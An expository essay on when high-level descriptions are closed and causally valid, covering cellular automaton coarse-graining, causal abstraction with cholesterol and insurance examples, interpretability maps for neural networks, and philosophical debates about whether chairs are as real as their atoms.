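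When a high-level description leaves out a variable that matters, that variable's influence reappears as noise and as memory, meaning that predictions depend on past states as well as the present one. The longer the omitted detail lasts, the further back the memory reaches. The atoms in a chair leg lose almost all trace of a knock within a tiny fraction of a second, so a description of the chair can ignore their vibrations, but it can't ignore a crack, which lasts until somebody mends it.

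Dislocations last too. After someone has bent a steel tube and straightened it, bending it again usually takes more force, because the first bend created new dislocations that hinder each other's movement. An engineer who leaves dislocations out of her equations has to include either the tube's history or a variable for how much the steel has hardened, which sums up the part of the history that matters.

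### Testing every summary of a simple system

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tried something close to listing and testing every possible summary of a system. They used systems much simpler than a steel chair, whose possible summaries nobody could list and test in full. Their *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives more detail.

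An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells that all update at once in discrete steps. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule gives a colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under some rules the cells soon settle down, while under others they keep producing patterns that look random. Stephen Wolfram, who numbered the rules from 0 to 255, suggested that most of the complicated ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the state after a million steps with much less work than running all million steps.

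Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a map P that turned each block into a single cell of a new automaton. If A is the original rule and B the new one, they required that

P(Aᴺ(row)) = B(P(row)) for every starting row.

Running the original for N steps and then summarising had to give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new automaton for one step. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of mapping blocks to single black or white cells, except the two that give all blocks the same colour. That left 65,534 maps at N = 4. In a second search, they merged two block patterns and then made any further mergers needed for consistency.

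Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They didn't know whether they had failed to find summaries for these rules because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason.

Rule 146 shows how a summary can work when the details look random. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all its cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black before. They do so because rule 146 can produce three black cells in a row only from five in a row, so wide black stretches shrink from both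 ends and new ones never form.

Changing a single cell between the wide stretches can alter the fine pattern across an ever larger area without ever affecting the blocks. So details can strongly affect one another without changing a summary.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, where a black cell is a car that moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. If we count the cars in each pair of cells, we can predict later counts from earlier counts alone. The three possible counts, zero, one and two, roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams.

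Rule 110 is a harder test because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries of it, but not very impressive ones. One merges only two of the 64 patterns that six cells can have. Another counts the five-cell block white, black, white, black, white as black and every other five-cell block as white. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the resulting automaton turns entirely white after one step, a prediction that Israeli and Goldenfeld admit is trivial.

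Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's 14-colour automaton, which can imitate any other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik left some entries in its rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in so that the cell keeps its colour in those cases. The completed automaton has a four-colour summary that never changes and tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

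These examples show that a system can have a predictable summary even when there is no shortcut for predicting its details. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. But the figure of 240 is weak evidence of how often a useful summary exists, because it counts any map that loses some but not all information. The search also gives no reason to expect that the summary somebody wants will be among those that work.

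Closed summaries were nevertheless far more common than chance would suggest. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a black-and-white summary. When Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such summaries of randomly chosen four-colour rules, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. They attribute the difference to the structure that a rule for blocks inherits from the simple local rule behind it. They also argue that almost every automaton has some summary at a large enough scale, but this rests on numerical experiments and an unproved conjecture, and many of these summaries are trivial.

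Larger blocks are hard to search because the number of possible maps grows so quickly, reaching 2¹²⁸ for blocks of N = 7 cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of that size by building each map one block pattern at a time and abandoning it as soon as the two routes gave different results. They found 56 new links between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but could not prove that they had found every link.

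### Levels that run like software

A programmer who writes c = a + b can predict c without knowing anything about the electrons in the computer. Rosas and colleagues use this as a model for closed levels in nature and describe each level by the computation it carries out.

A causal state is a group of all the possible histories of a process that give the same forecast of its future. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form an ε-machine, the smallest model that forecasts as well as the full history. A chair known to have started out sound is in a different causal state after standing for one month than after standing for two, because its risk of collapse is different.

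A high-level description is informationally closed if its own history predicts its future as well as the low-level history does. It is causally closed if a machine that forecasts its future from its own history matches one that forecasts the same future from the low-level history. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, although the second sounds stricter.

Computational closure means that the high-level ε-machine is a coarse-grained version of the low-level one. A scientist can then derive the high-level theory by simplifying the low-level one, without starting again from the data. If a summary depends only on the present state, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold.

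One of their examples shows why. A token moves among four squares. If it is on square 1 or 3, its next position is square 1 or 2 with equal chance. If it is on square 2 or 4, its next position is square 3 or 4 with equal chance. An observer sees only whether the token is in the first pair of squares (1 and 2) or the second (3 and 4). If all four squares were equally likely at the start, the sequence of pairs looks like a series of fair coin tosses. The machine for coin tosses has a single state, so it is a coarse-grained version of any machine. The level of pairs is therefore computationally closed, even though anyone who knows the exact square can predict the next pair with certainty.

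A model of gas in two connected chambers passes the stricter test. At each step, one of n molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are where, so z is a closed description. For 40 molecules, z has 41 possible values, compared with about a trillion possible arrangements of the individual molecules.

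Rosas and colleagues give a similar result for the energy of a magnet, but they assume that swapping any two of its spins leaves the energy unchanged. In many magnets, each spin interacts mainly with its neighbours. Two arrangements of spins can then have the same energy but different chances of gaining or losing energy at the next step, so the current energy alone is not enough to predict how the energy will change.

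Closure doesn't make a description useful either. Pure noise is informationally closed, since no amount of detail helps predict it. Rosas and colleagues can exclude noise because its ε-machine has only one state and so does no computation, but other useless variables pass this test. In rule 150, whether the number of black cells is even or odd never changes, and by their standard this counts as a real computation that stores one bit. Likewise, whether the chair's left front leg contains an even number of atoms would be perfectly predictable if no atoms entered or left.

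The theory is also hard to apply to large systems because estimating their ε-machines takes a lot of data and computation. Its proofs assume discrete states and statistics that stay constant, which an ageing chair does not have.

Later papers disagree about how much closure explains. The review *Emergence* (2025) finds it unclear how the three kinds of closure relate to the older idea that emergence means novelty. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats ε-machines as a special case of a more general theory based on interventions, but says existing versions are hard to use on complex systems that involve chance.

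*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) takes a different approach, in which a high level can add causal power by making the links between causes and effects less uncertain, even if the level is fully reducible. The gain disappears if there is no uncertainty about effects at the low level and no common causes. This added power can't improve prediction for someone with unlimited computing power, because Rosas and colleagues prove that the low-level history always forecasts the high-level future at least as well as the high-level history does.

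### Descriptions that are nearly closed

Few everyday descriptions pass the test exactly. Rosas and colleagues note that lumpability is the exception, because with most ways of grouping a Markov chain's states, predicting the next group requires knowing earlier groups as well as the current one. A reasoner therefore needs to know how badly a description fails. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) measures this by the distance between the two sides of the commuting equation. When that distance is smaller, looking at the details improves predictions less.

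Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, also takes into account what people want to know. He imagines someone who has only the summary and fills in the missing details by assuming as little as possible beyond it, which means choosing the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits the summary. Millidge then compares this person's answers to a set of questions with the answers from the real system, and calls the average difference the leakiness of the abstraction. The same summary can be very leaky for one set of questions and hardly leaky for another. In *Public Static*, Wentworth narrows down the questions by requiring a summary to keep only what matters to things far away.

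Suppose the host ignores the crack and assumes that any standing chair has a 2% risk of collapse each month. For a new chair and a single dinner, her estimate of the risk is too high by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and she will never notice. A hire firm that buys 1,000 sound chairs and makes the same assumption will expect about 215 of them to collapse in the first year. The three-state chain predicts about 90, so the firm would save money by recording when it bought each chair.

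## When can one act on a high-level description?

A hire firm can use purchase dates to predict how many of its chairs will collapse, because more of the older chairs have cracks. Writing later dates in its ledger wouldn't prevent any collapses, but mending the welds would lower the risk. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, and the result can be very different from what one would expect after observing that value.

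The ledger is an easy case, since a date in a book obviously has no effect on a weld. A high-level variable is more likely to mislead when setting it does have effects, but those effects depend on how it is set.

### Two ways to raise total cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol mainly in two kinds of particle, LDL and HDL. On the usual account, LDL raises the rate of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A nutritionist may still want to simplify her data by adding the two into total cholesterol. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed this sum in 2004 as a case of ambiguous manipulation. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the same example to show what can go wrong when a summary loses detail.

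Suppose a risk score rises by 2 for every unit of LDL and falls by 1 for every unit of HDL. (These numbers are illustrative, not medical estimates.) There are many ways to raise total cholesterol by 10 units.

| Method | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL only | +10 | 0 | +20 |
| Four parts LDL to one part HDL | +8 | +2 | +14 |
| Equal parts | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| HDL only | 0 | +10 | −10 |
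| LDL up, HDL down | +20 | −10 | +50 |

Suppose everyone in a town eats much the same food, and people with higher total cholesterol always have four extra units of LDL for each extra unit of HDL. A doctor there finds that risk rises by 1.4 for every unit of total cholesterol, and her predictions are perfect. Then a company sells a drug that raises HDL by 10 and leaves LDL unchanged. She expects her patients' risk to rise by 14, but it falls by 10. She could not have foreseen this from her records, because the effect of raising total cholesterol by 10 depends on how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL.

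Heavier chairs in a showroom may well be harder to tip over, but adding a kilogram to a chair can make it more or less stable, depending on where the weight goes. Suppose an empty 5 kg chair has its centre of mass 45 cm above the floor and 20 cm in front of the rear feet. It falls backwards once it tilts past about 24 degrees. Fixing the extra kilogram at floor level, midway between the legs, increases that angle to 28 degrees. Hanging it from the top of the backrest, 90 cm up and directly above the rear feet, reduces the angle to 18 degrees.

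### When two causal models agree

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes its value from its direct causes. To run the model, we start with the variables that have no causes in the model and work forward. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. If a doctor sets LDL to 140, the patient's diet no longer affects LDL, but LDL still affects risk as before.

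Causal abstraction is a relation between two such models, a detailed one, L, and a coarse one, H. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a general three-part definition, which they trace to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017).

The first is a map τ from low-level values to high-level values. This is the coarse-graining map again, applied to the variables of a causal model. For cholesterol, τ replaces LDL and HDL with their sum and leaves the risk variable unchanged.

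The second is a map ω from low-level interventions to high-level ones. For example, it maps "set LDL to 140 and HDL to 50" to "set the total to 190". Both maps may leave some cases out. A chair sawn into pieces, for example, is neither upright nor tipped over.

The third is the requirement that the two routes agree:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i.

To compute the left side of the equation, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and summarise the result. To compute the right side, we first translate the intervention, then run the coarse model. The equation is the same as the commuting condition for prediction, except that an intervention replaces the passage of time.

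Total cholesterol fails this requirement. If risk is scored as 2 × LDL − HDL, a patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180 and a risk score of 210. Raising her LDL to 140 gives a score of 230, while raising her HDL to 60 gives 200. Both changes set the total to 190, but a model that contains only the total can give only one risk score for 190. Total cholesterol therefore violates what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects, as far as the high-level model can express those effects.

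A better summary would mend this case. If the nutritionist records 2 × LDL − HDL instead of the sum, any two interventions with the same summary have the same effect on heart risk. The new variable is made for that one outcome, though, and would fail for a second outcome that depended on LDL and HDL in other proportions. (Whether such a summary can itself be a cause, when LDL and HDL already do all the work, is a separate question that philosophers call causal exclusion.)

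Beckers and Halpern (2019) gave stricter definitions, in which the map between values determines the map between interventions. In the version called constructive abstraction, we sort the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap, possibly leaving some out, and compute each high-level variable from its own group. Setting all the variables in a group then has a high-level counterpart, but setting LDL alone does not, because total cholesterol would still depend on HDL.

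The chair shows why this can be too strict. The host treats the chair's position and orientation as separate variables, and she can change either without changing the other. But both depend on the positions of all the atoms, so we can't divide the atoms into two groups that each determine one variable. We first have to rewrite the atoms' coordinates as a centre of mass, an orientation and the positions of the atoms relative to these. The new coordinates are then easy to group. Geiger and colleagues call such a reversible rewriting a translation, and allow one before the grouping. How much freedom to allow in the translation is the most disputed point in the theory.

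### Which interventions count

Whether one can act on a high-level description depends on which low-level interventions are allowed. For a gas in a 10 cm cubical box, the high-level description is the number of molecules, the volume, the temperature and the pressure, and a simple law gives the pressure from the other three. People can reliably act on this description by heating the box, letting in more gas or moving a piston slowly.

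Suppose somebody could push all the molecules into one corner, an eighth of the box, without changing their speeds. The number of molecules, the volume of the box and the average energy would not change, so the gas law would still give the same pressure on every wall. But the pressure beside the corner would actually be about eight times higher, and there would be almost no pressure on the far walls for roughly a ten-thousandth of a second.

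Adding a variable for how evenly the gas is spread would not exclude every such case. If the gas expands from the corner until it fills the box, and the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, the molecules will soon gather in the corner again, although the density was uniform at the moment of reversal.

Neither event happens by chance. If each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that N of them are all in that corner is 1 in 8ᴺ, and a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. We can therefore ignore such states when we only predict, but not when we intervene, because an intervention may produce a state that the system would never have reached by itself. We can rely on the gas law when we heat or compress a gas because heaters and pistons give the molecules time to spread out, and nobody has a tool for placing them one by one.

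The host's rule that an upright, intact chair holds a sitter also depends on how someone sets the chair upright. When she lifts a fallen chair by hand, she changes the variable "upright" without affecting the welds. A removal man who kicks the chair upright may also crack a weld.

A coarse model more easily qualifies as an abstraction of a detailed one when fewer interventions are allowed. If the town's usual diet is the only way to change cholesterol, total cholesterol is a valid causal variable, with an effect of 1.4 per unit. If no interventions are allowed, the coarse model only has to predict what the system does when left alone. A claim that one model abstracts another is therefore incomplete unless it lists the allowed interventions, and it can become false when a new tool, or an optimiser that tries unusual actions, introduces interventions outside that list.

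### How large is the disagreement?

As with prediction, we can measure how badly a summary fails. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) does this with abstraction error. For each choice of which high-level variables to set and which to read, we measure the distance between the results of the two routes. The abstraction error is the largest of these distances, and an abstraction is consistent if its error is zero.

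Suppose we allow only interventions that raise total cholesterol by 10 without lowering either LDL or HDL. The detailed model gives changes in risk from −10 to +20, while the coarse model gives a single number c, so the worst-case error is the larger of 20 − c and c + 10. This is smallest at c = 5, where it is 15. The doctor's figure of 14 has a worst-case error of 24, because the HDL drug changes risk by −10. If we also allow interventions that lower one kind of cholesterol while raising the other, the worst-case error has no upper limit in this simple model.

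Schooltink and Zennaro define the error separately for observing and for intervening. In the town where LDL and HDL always rise four to one, the error for observing is zero, because every patient there fits the pattern. The same summary, with the same figure of 1.4 per unit, is off by as much as 24 when used for intervening.

Other researchers average the error over interventions instead of taking the worst error. If every mixture of extra LDL and HDL is equally likely, a coarse model that uses c = 5 is wrong by 7.5 on average, half its worst error. An average is easier to estimate from a sample, but it is useful only to someone whose interventions resemble the sampled ones.

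### Acting on a summary that has lost something

Xia and Bareinboim point out that people can rarely check the invariance condition because they rarely know the true low-level model. They add that routine ways of compressing data violate the condition whenever the discarded information matters later. They propose keeping such summaries but changing what it means to intervene on them. Setting a high-level variable to a value then means drawing at random from the low-level values that correspond to that value.

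Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to an approved claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. If an analyst groups the plans by price, the effect of giving someone a cheap plan is ambiguous, because the probability of approval is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2.

The first company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, while the second company does the reverse. If we fill in the missing detail from these shares, a cheap plan from the first company is plan 1 four times out of five, and the probability of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a cheap plan from the second company, the probability is 0.26. In the detailed model, the company makes no difference once we know the plan, but in the coarse model it still matters after we know that the plan is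 cheap, because the two companies sell the cheap plans in different proportions.

This makes "give her a cheap plan" a well-defined action with calculable odds. Xia and Bareinboim also prove a criterion for when such effects can be estimated from limited data, and test the method on images. But the odds hold only for someone who chooses among the cheap plans the way the companies do. A broker who always picks plan 1 gets 0.9 every time. Similarly, the doctor's +14 is a fair forecast for a patient who simply eats more of the local food, but it doesn't help in choosing between two drugs.

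### Testing the measures on systems with known answers

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* describes a direct test of the available measures of whether a high-level model of a complicated system is right. The team assembled ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are not in dispute. They included a gas of individual particles, explained by the gas law; individual predators and prey, explained by equations for their populations; and the transistors of the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, explained by its logic gates and instructions. For each system, the team wrote the map between levels by hand, then made broken versions by altering the model, the map or the conditions.

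More than thirty measures were tried. Some compared only the outputs of the two models, while others compared how outputs respond to inputs, information content, or the results of interventions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good measure had to give at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. The measures based on interventions were best at separating correct explanations from broken ones and also applied to the most systems.

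Six further experiments used faults that were invisible to observation or appeared only under particular interventions, so measures based on observation were bound to do badly. The failure of some interventional measures is more informative. Interchange intervention accuracy, which is popular in research on neural networks, revealed only two of the six faults, while the team's own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, revealed all six.

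It did so partly because it includes interventions on the low-level variables that an explanation leaves out. In one experiment, a hidden variable influenced the result. The error was near one with these interventions but near zero without them, as if the explanation were correct. To test the host's furniture model this way, someone would crack the welds of some upright chairs and see whether the chairs still held a sitter.

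About 30 sampled interventions were enough in most of the systems. The team also planted an error that appeared only when the first number in a list was the smallest, and found that the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. In general, finding an error that affects a fraction p of cases takes on the order of 1/p interventions. This is practical for an error that affects one case in a hundred, but a sample of random positions would never include the gas in its corner.

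These results favour interventional tests, but they have three limitations. The same people designed the winning measure and the six faults. Only two of the ten systems had any left-out variables to disturb, so the extra check made no difference for the other eight. All the high-level models were deterministic, unlike the chain of sound, cracked and collapsed chairs.

### Joining partial models

A bounded reasoner seldom has one detailed model of everything she wants to summarise. Schooltink and Zennaro therefore drop the requirement that a detailed model account for every variable in the coarse one. Several detailed models can then each describe part of the coarse model, an arrangement they call a causal embedding.

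They illustrate this with a forest. One group of researchers has modelled hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another has modelled wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. Neither model covers hunters, predators, deer and squirrels together, but both fit into a coarse model that does, once we merge the two species of deer into one population and the wolves and eagles into "predators". Researchers can then pool data recorded at different levels of detail. The models have to share some variables, since two data sets with nothing in common contain no information about how the variables in one relate to those in the other. An engineer's model of a chair's welds and an ergonomist's model of how people sit could be joined through a shared variable, the load on the seat.

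Another difficulty is that the field has accumulated many slightly different definitions of abstraction. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate them in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. They treat a model as something that answers queries, such as how risk will be distributed if someone sets LDL. An abstraction translates queries between two models so that, for every query, translating first and then answering gives the same result as answering first and then translating. Category theorists call this pattern a natural transformation.

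The restatement shows that we can either start from particular low-level interventions and ask what each counts as, or start from a high-level action such as "set the total" and ask which low-level action carries it out. Researchers usually present their definitions in the first form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the second is more fundamental for many of them. They also define a stronger relation, in which each mechanism of the coarse model must correspond to a definite arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed one, so matching answers to queries about the whole model is not enough. They leave open how often ordinary examples meet this standard.

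### Could anything be an abstraction of anything?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple definitions of computation fit almost any object. For example, a chair's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so anyone can write a dictionary that maps the first arrangement to the first step of a chess program, the second to the second step, and so on, which would mean the chair is playing chess. David Chalmers and others replied that the parts of a system must also match the program in what they would have done under other conditions. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, and the chess dictionary fails it because it covers only what did happen.

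Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the reply is not enough by itself. They study neural networks, in which each layer of numbers is computed from the layer before. Researchers who want to know whether a network uses a certain algorithm treat the algorithm as the high-level model. Information in a network is usually spread over many numbers, as the chair's position is spread over its atoms, so they translate each layer before grouping its variables. Sutter and colleagues let the translation be any reversible function at all. They then prove that every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

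- the possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the input can be recovered from each layer's state, so a flexible enough translation can map that state to the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After an intervention, the translation can select a layer state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give. The theorem covers only interventions that use values that could arise from actual inputs.

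Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. They copied part of a network's state from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. One task was to judge whether two pairs of items were both matched or both mismatched. When translations had to be linear, which amounts to rotating the space of a layer's values, the fit to an algorithm that compares each pair separately became much worse in the third layer. With flexible translations, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, and even a network with random weights fitted the algorithm more than 80% of the time.

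In another task, language models had to work out that if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, she gives it to Juana. With flexible translations, an algorithm for this task perfectly fit even models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so the translations were evidently doing it for them. The dilemma in the title is that researchers who allow only linear translations may miss whatever a network stores in another form, but if they allow any translation, they will find any algorithm they look for. Nobody has a principled rule for choosing a point in between.

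These experiments used interchange intervention accuracy, which checks only final outputs and did poorly in the test on simulated systems. A stricter measure, such as the Causal Abstraction Error, might have exposed some of the false matches, but it would not remove the problem. It also takes the map as given, and its designers concede that someone could make a map complicated enough to pass.

A better defence is to test the map on new cases that differ enough from its training examples. Sutter and colleagues found that their learned maps worked well on new examples of the familiar kind, but fit poorly on names that had not occurred in training. They describe the perfect map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs.

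Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They argue that even a contrived map fully specifies how to control the system in the algorithm's terms, which is all that someone studying one fixed behaviour of one fixed system could need. But people nearly always want to know what the system will do next. Suppose a child can look at two shapes and two faces and say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should manage the same task with arrows pointing up and down. A map contrived to fit the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a good map must use the features that the system uses when it handles new inputs.

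They also stress that the contrived maps were hard to find, but this was true for only one of the three algorithms in the matching task. Flexible translations succeeded almost completely for the other two.

Linear translations have a decent record by this standard. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found by linear translation helped to predict how language models would perform on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in another currency. They knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do store such variables non-linearly, so linearity is only a sensible first guess.

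A bounded reasoner can also reject contrived maps because they take too much work to use. The host can see whether her chair is upright and can set it upright with one hand. A contrived dictionary might translate arrangements of the atoms in the chair's steel into positions in a chess game. To make a move in that game, she would have to look up the right arrangement in a dictionary far larger than the list of atoms she had no room to store, and then put about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms into exactly that arrangement.

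## Are chairs as real as the molecules in them?

The host ignores the chess game that somebody could read into her chair, because following it would take far too much work. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't settle whether the chair is more real than the game, or as real as the iron atoms.

The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington opened *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) by saying that he had sat down to write at two tables. The familiar table is coloured, lasting and above all solid. The scientific table is mostly empty space, with tiny electric charges rushing about. The charges take up less than a billionth of the table's bulk, but they hold up his paper by constantly striking it from below. Eddington said that everything around him, including the chairs, had a duplicate of this kind, and that according to modern physics only the scientific table is really there.

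Susan Stebbing objected in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937) that people learn what "solid" means from things like tables and planks. A physicist who discovers large gaps between the electric charges in a table has learned what solid things are like inside, but hasn't shown that nothing is solid. If she is right, Eddington was describing the same table in two ways.

### Doing without chairs

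Some philosophers have gone further than Eddington and denied that there are any chairs. In "There Are No Ordinary Things" (1979), Peter Unger argued that removing one atom from a chair never turns it into something else. By that reasoning, we should still have a chair after removing all 5 × 10²⁵ of its atoms. Unger concluded that there never was a chair. Most philosophers reply that "chair" can have clear cases even though its boundary is vague.

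Peter van Inwagen's *Material Beings* (1990) argues that several things make up one further thing only when their joint activity is a life. On this view, there are people and cats but no chairs, only particles "arranged chairwise". Trenton Merricks's *Objects and Persons* (2001) argues that when a baseball seems to break a window, the atoms arranged like a baseball do all the breaking. The baseball itself would cause nothing, so we have no reason to believe it exists.

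Van Inwagen can agree with nearly everything the host says if she lets him rephrase it. But he needs the idea of a chair to explain which arrangements are chairwise. He and the host also make the same predictions about which seats will hold which guests, so no experiment could settle their disagreement.

### One level of reality

In *Reductionism* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that chairs are real but argues that reality has only one level, and that the many levels we use to describe it are features of our models. An engineer can simulate the airflow around a Boeing 747 without representing any quarks. In principle, a model that contained only particle fields would predict the flight even better, without explicitly representing the wings. That model would contain all the facts about the wings, but somebody would have to work them out.

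Yudkowsky describes a man who said he had been a naval gunner and insisted that relativity gives wrong answers for artillery shells, because Newton's laws govern things at that speed. Yudkowsky holds that relativity applies to the shell too but makes almost no difference. At 800 metres per second, the correction is about four parts in a trillion, or less than a thousandth of a millimetre over a range of 20 km.

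His essay *Reductive Reference* argues that ordinary objects are still real. Hands exist, he argues, even though they are not fundamental. He compares a word like "snow" to a promissory note because people can sort snow from other things without knowing which arrangements of quarks count as snow, trusting that a fairly simple boundary exists. A snowflake would still be a snowflake even if quarks turned out to consist of something else.

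On this view, molecules are no more real than chairs. A molecule consists of nuclei and electrons, and the nuclei consist of quarks, so on Yudkowsky's account molecules belong to the map just as chairs do. It is also uncertain whether the territory has a bottom level. One reader of the essay asked how anyone could know that it does, and List argues that an endless series of lower levels is at least coherent. He adds that scientists have repeatedly thought they had found the smallest building blocks, only to find smaller ones.

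Another reader objected that something in the world must make such maps possible. Yudkowsky's account explains why a reasoner with limited resources wants a short description of a chair, but a short description works only if the chair itself has regularities.

### Patterns that are worth using

Daniel Dennett's paper "Real Patterns" (1991) uses those regularities as the test of what is real. One of his examples is a frame of 900 dots in alternating blocks of black and white, with some dots flipped by random noise. Describing the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the blocks and listing the exceptions is usually shorter. The list takes about 70 bits if the noise has flipped 1% of the dots, 420 bits at 10% and 725 bits at 25%. At 50%, the list takes all 900 bits and no pattern remains.

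For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. A user may also save effort by ignoring the exceptions. At the 10% noise level, someone who assumes the blocks have no exceptions will be right about 90% of the dots, much better than chance, with almost no effort. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid, five live cells can form a "glider" that moves one square diagonally every four steps. To find where a lone glider will be after 400 steps, a player can move it 100 squares diagonally without working out the steps in between.

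Chairs easily pass this test. The host's short description is enough to predict that her guest will still be sitting at the end of the meal, and nobody could get that answer by simulating the atoms. A closed description is ideal, but Dennett doesn't require one, since a pattern with exceptions can still be worth using. The chess game fails the test because the dictionary it needs is longer than the list of atoms.

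Dennett accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one crude but easy to compute with, the other more accurate but requiring more computation. James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a stricter standard that didn't depend on what anyone finds convenient. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), they require, roughly, that a real pattern support predictions about new cases and carry information that no pattern requiring less computation supplies. An object that consists of one chair leg and the Moon fails the second requirement, because anyone who tracks the leg and the Moon separately already knows everything about it.

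They apply the standard to the objects of physics as well as to furniture, so an atom is real for the same reason a chair is. They also hold that what exists depends on the scale, so there are chairs at the scale of a metre, but somebody working at the scale of an atom would find no such pattern.

The philosopher of physics David Wallace supports this with the example of phonons, which are packets of vibration in a crystal. Physicists explain how the crystal stores heat by counting phonons, each of which has its own energy, and phonons travel and collide much as particles do. A phonon isn't made of any particular atoms, but physicists could hardly do without phonons. They also describe electrons and photons as disturbances in underlying fields, so it is hard to dismiss phonons as mere patterns without dismissing electrons and photons too.

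Christian List goes beyond patterns and holds that levels of description correspond to levels in reality. He assigns facts, rather than things, to levels, because a single computer has both physical and computational properties and so belongs to no single level. The world at a given level is all the facts at that level. He argues that it would be a kind of miracle if scientists did so well with several levels of description and nothing in reality corresponded to them. John Heil has objected that this infers the structure of the world from the structure of our language.

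List is right that the success needs explaining, but real patterns seem enough to explain it. If one set of physical facts contains regularities that a short description can capture, the host's rules will work whether or not reality also has layers.

### Bridge laws, money and chairs

If the chair is a pattern in the atoms, we might expect to derive the truths about chairs from the truths about atoms. Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of such derivations in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his account, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's laws. When the higher-level theory uses a term the lower-level one lacks, the derivation also needs a bridge law connecting the two vocabularies.

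His best-known example is temperature. Take N molecules of mass m in a cubical box with sides of length L. A molecule that crosses the box at speed u hits the same wall every 2L/u seconds and transfers momentum 2mu each time, so its average force on the wall is mu²/L. If we add up the molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and assume that the motion is shared equally among the three directions, we get

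pV = (2/3) × N × (average kinetic energy of a molecule).

Here p is the pressure and V the volume. Temperature does not appear, because this is pure mechanics. But measurements show that pV = NkT for a thin gas, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The two equations agree if

average kinetic energy = (3/2)kT.

This is the bridge law. At 20°C it gives each molecule about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

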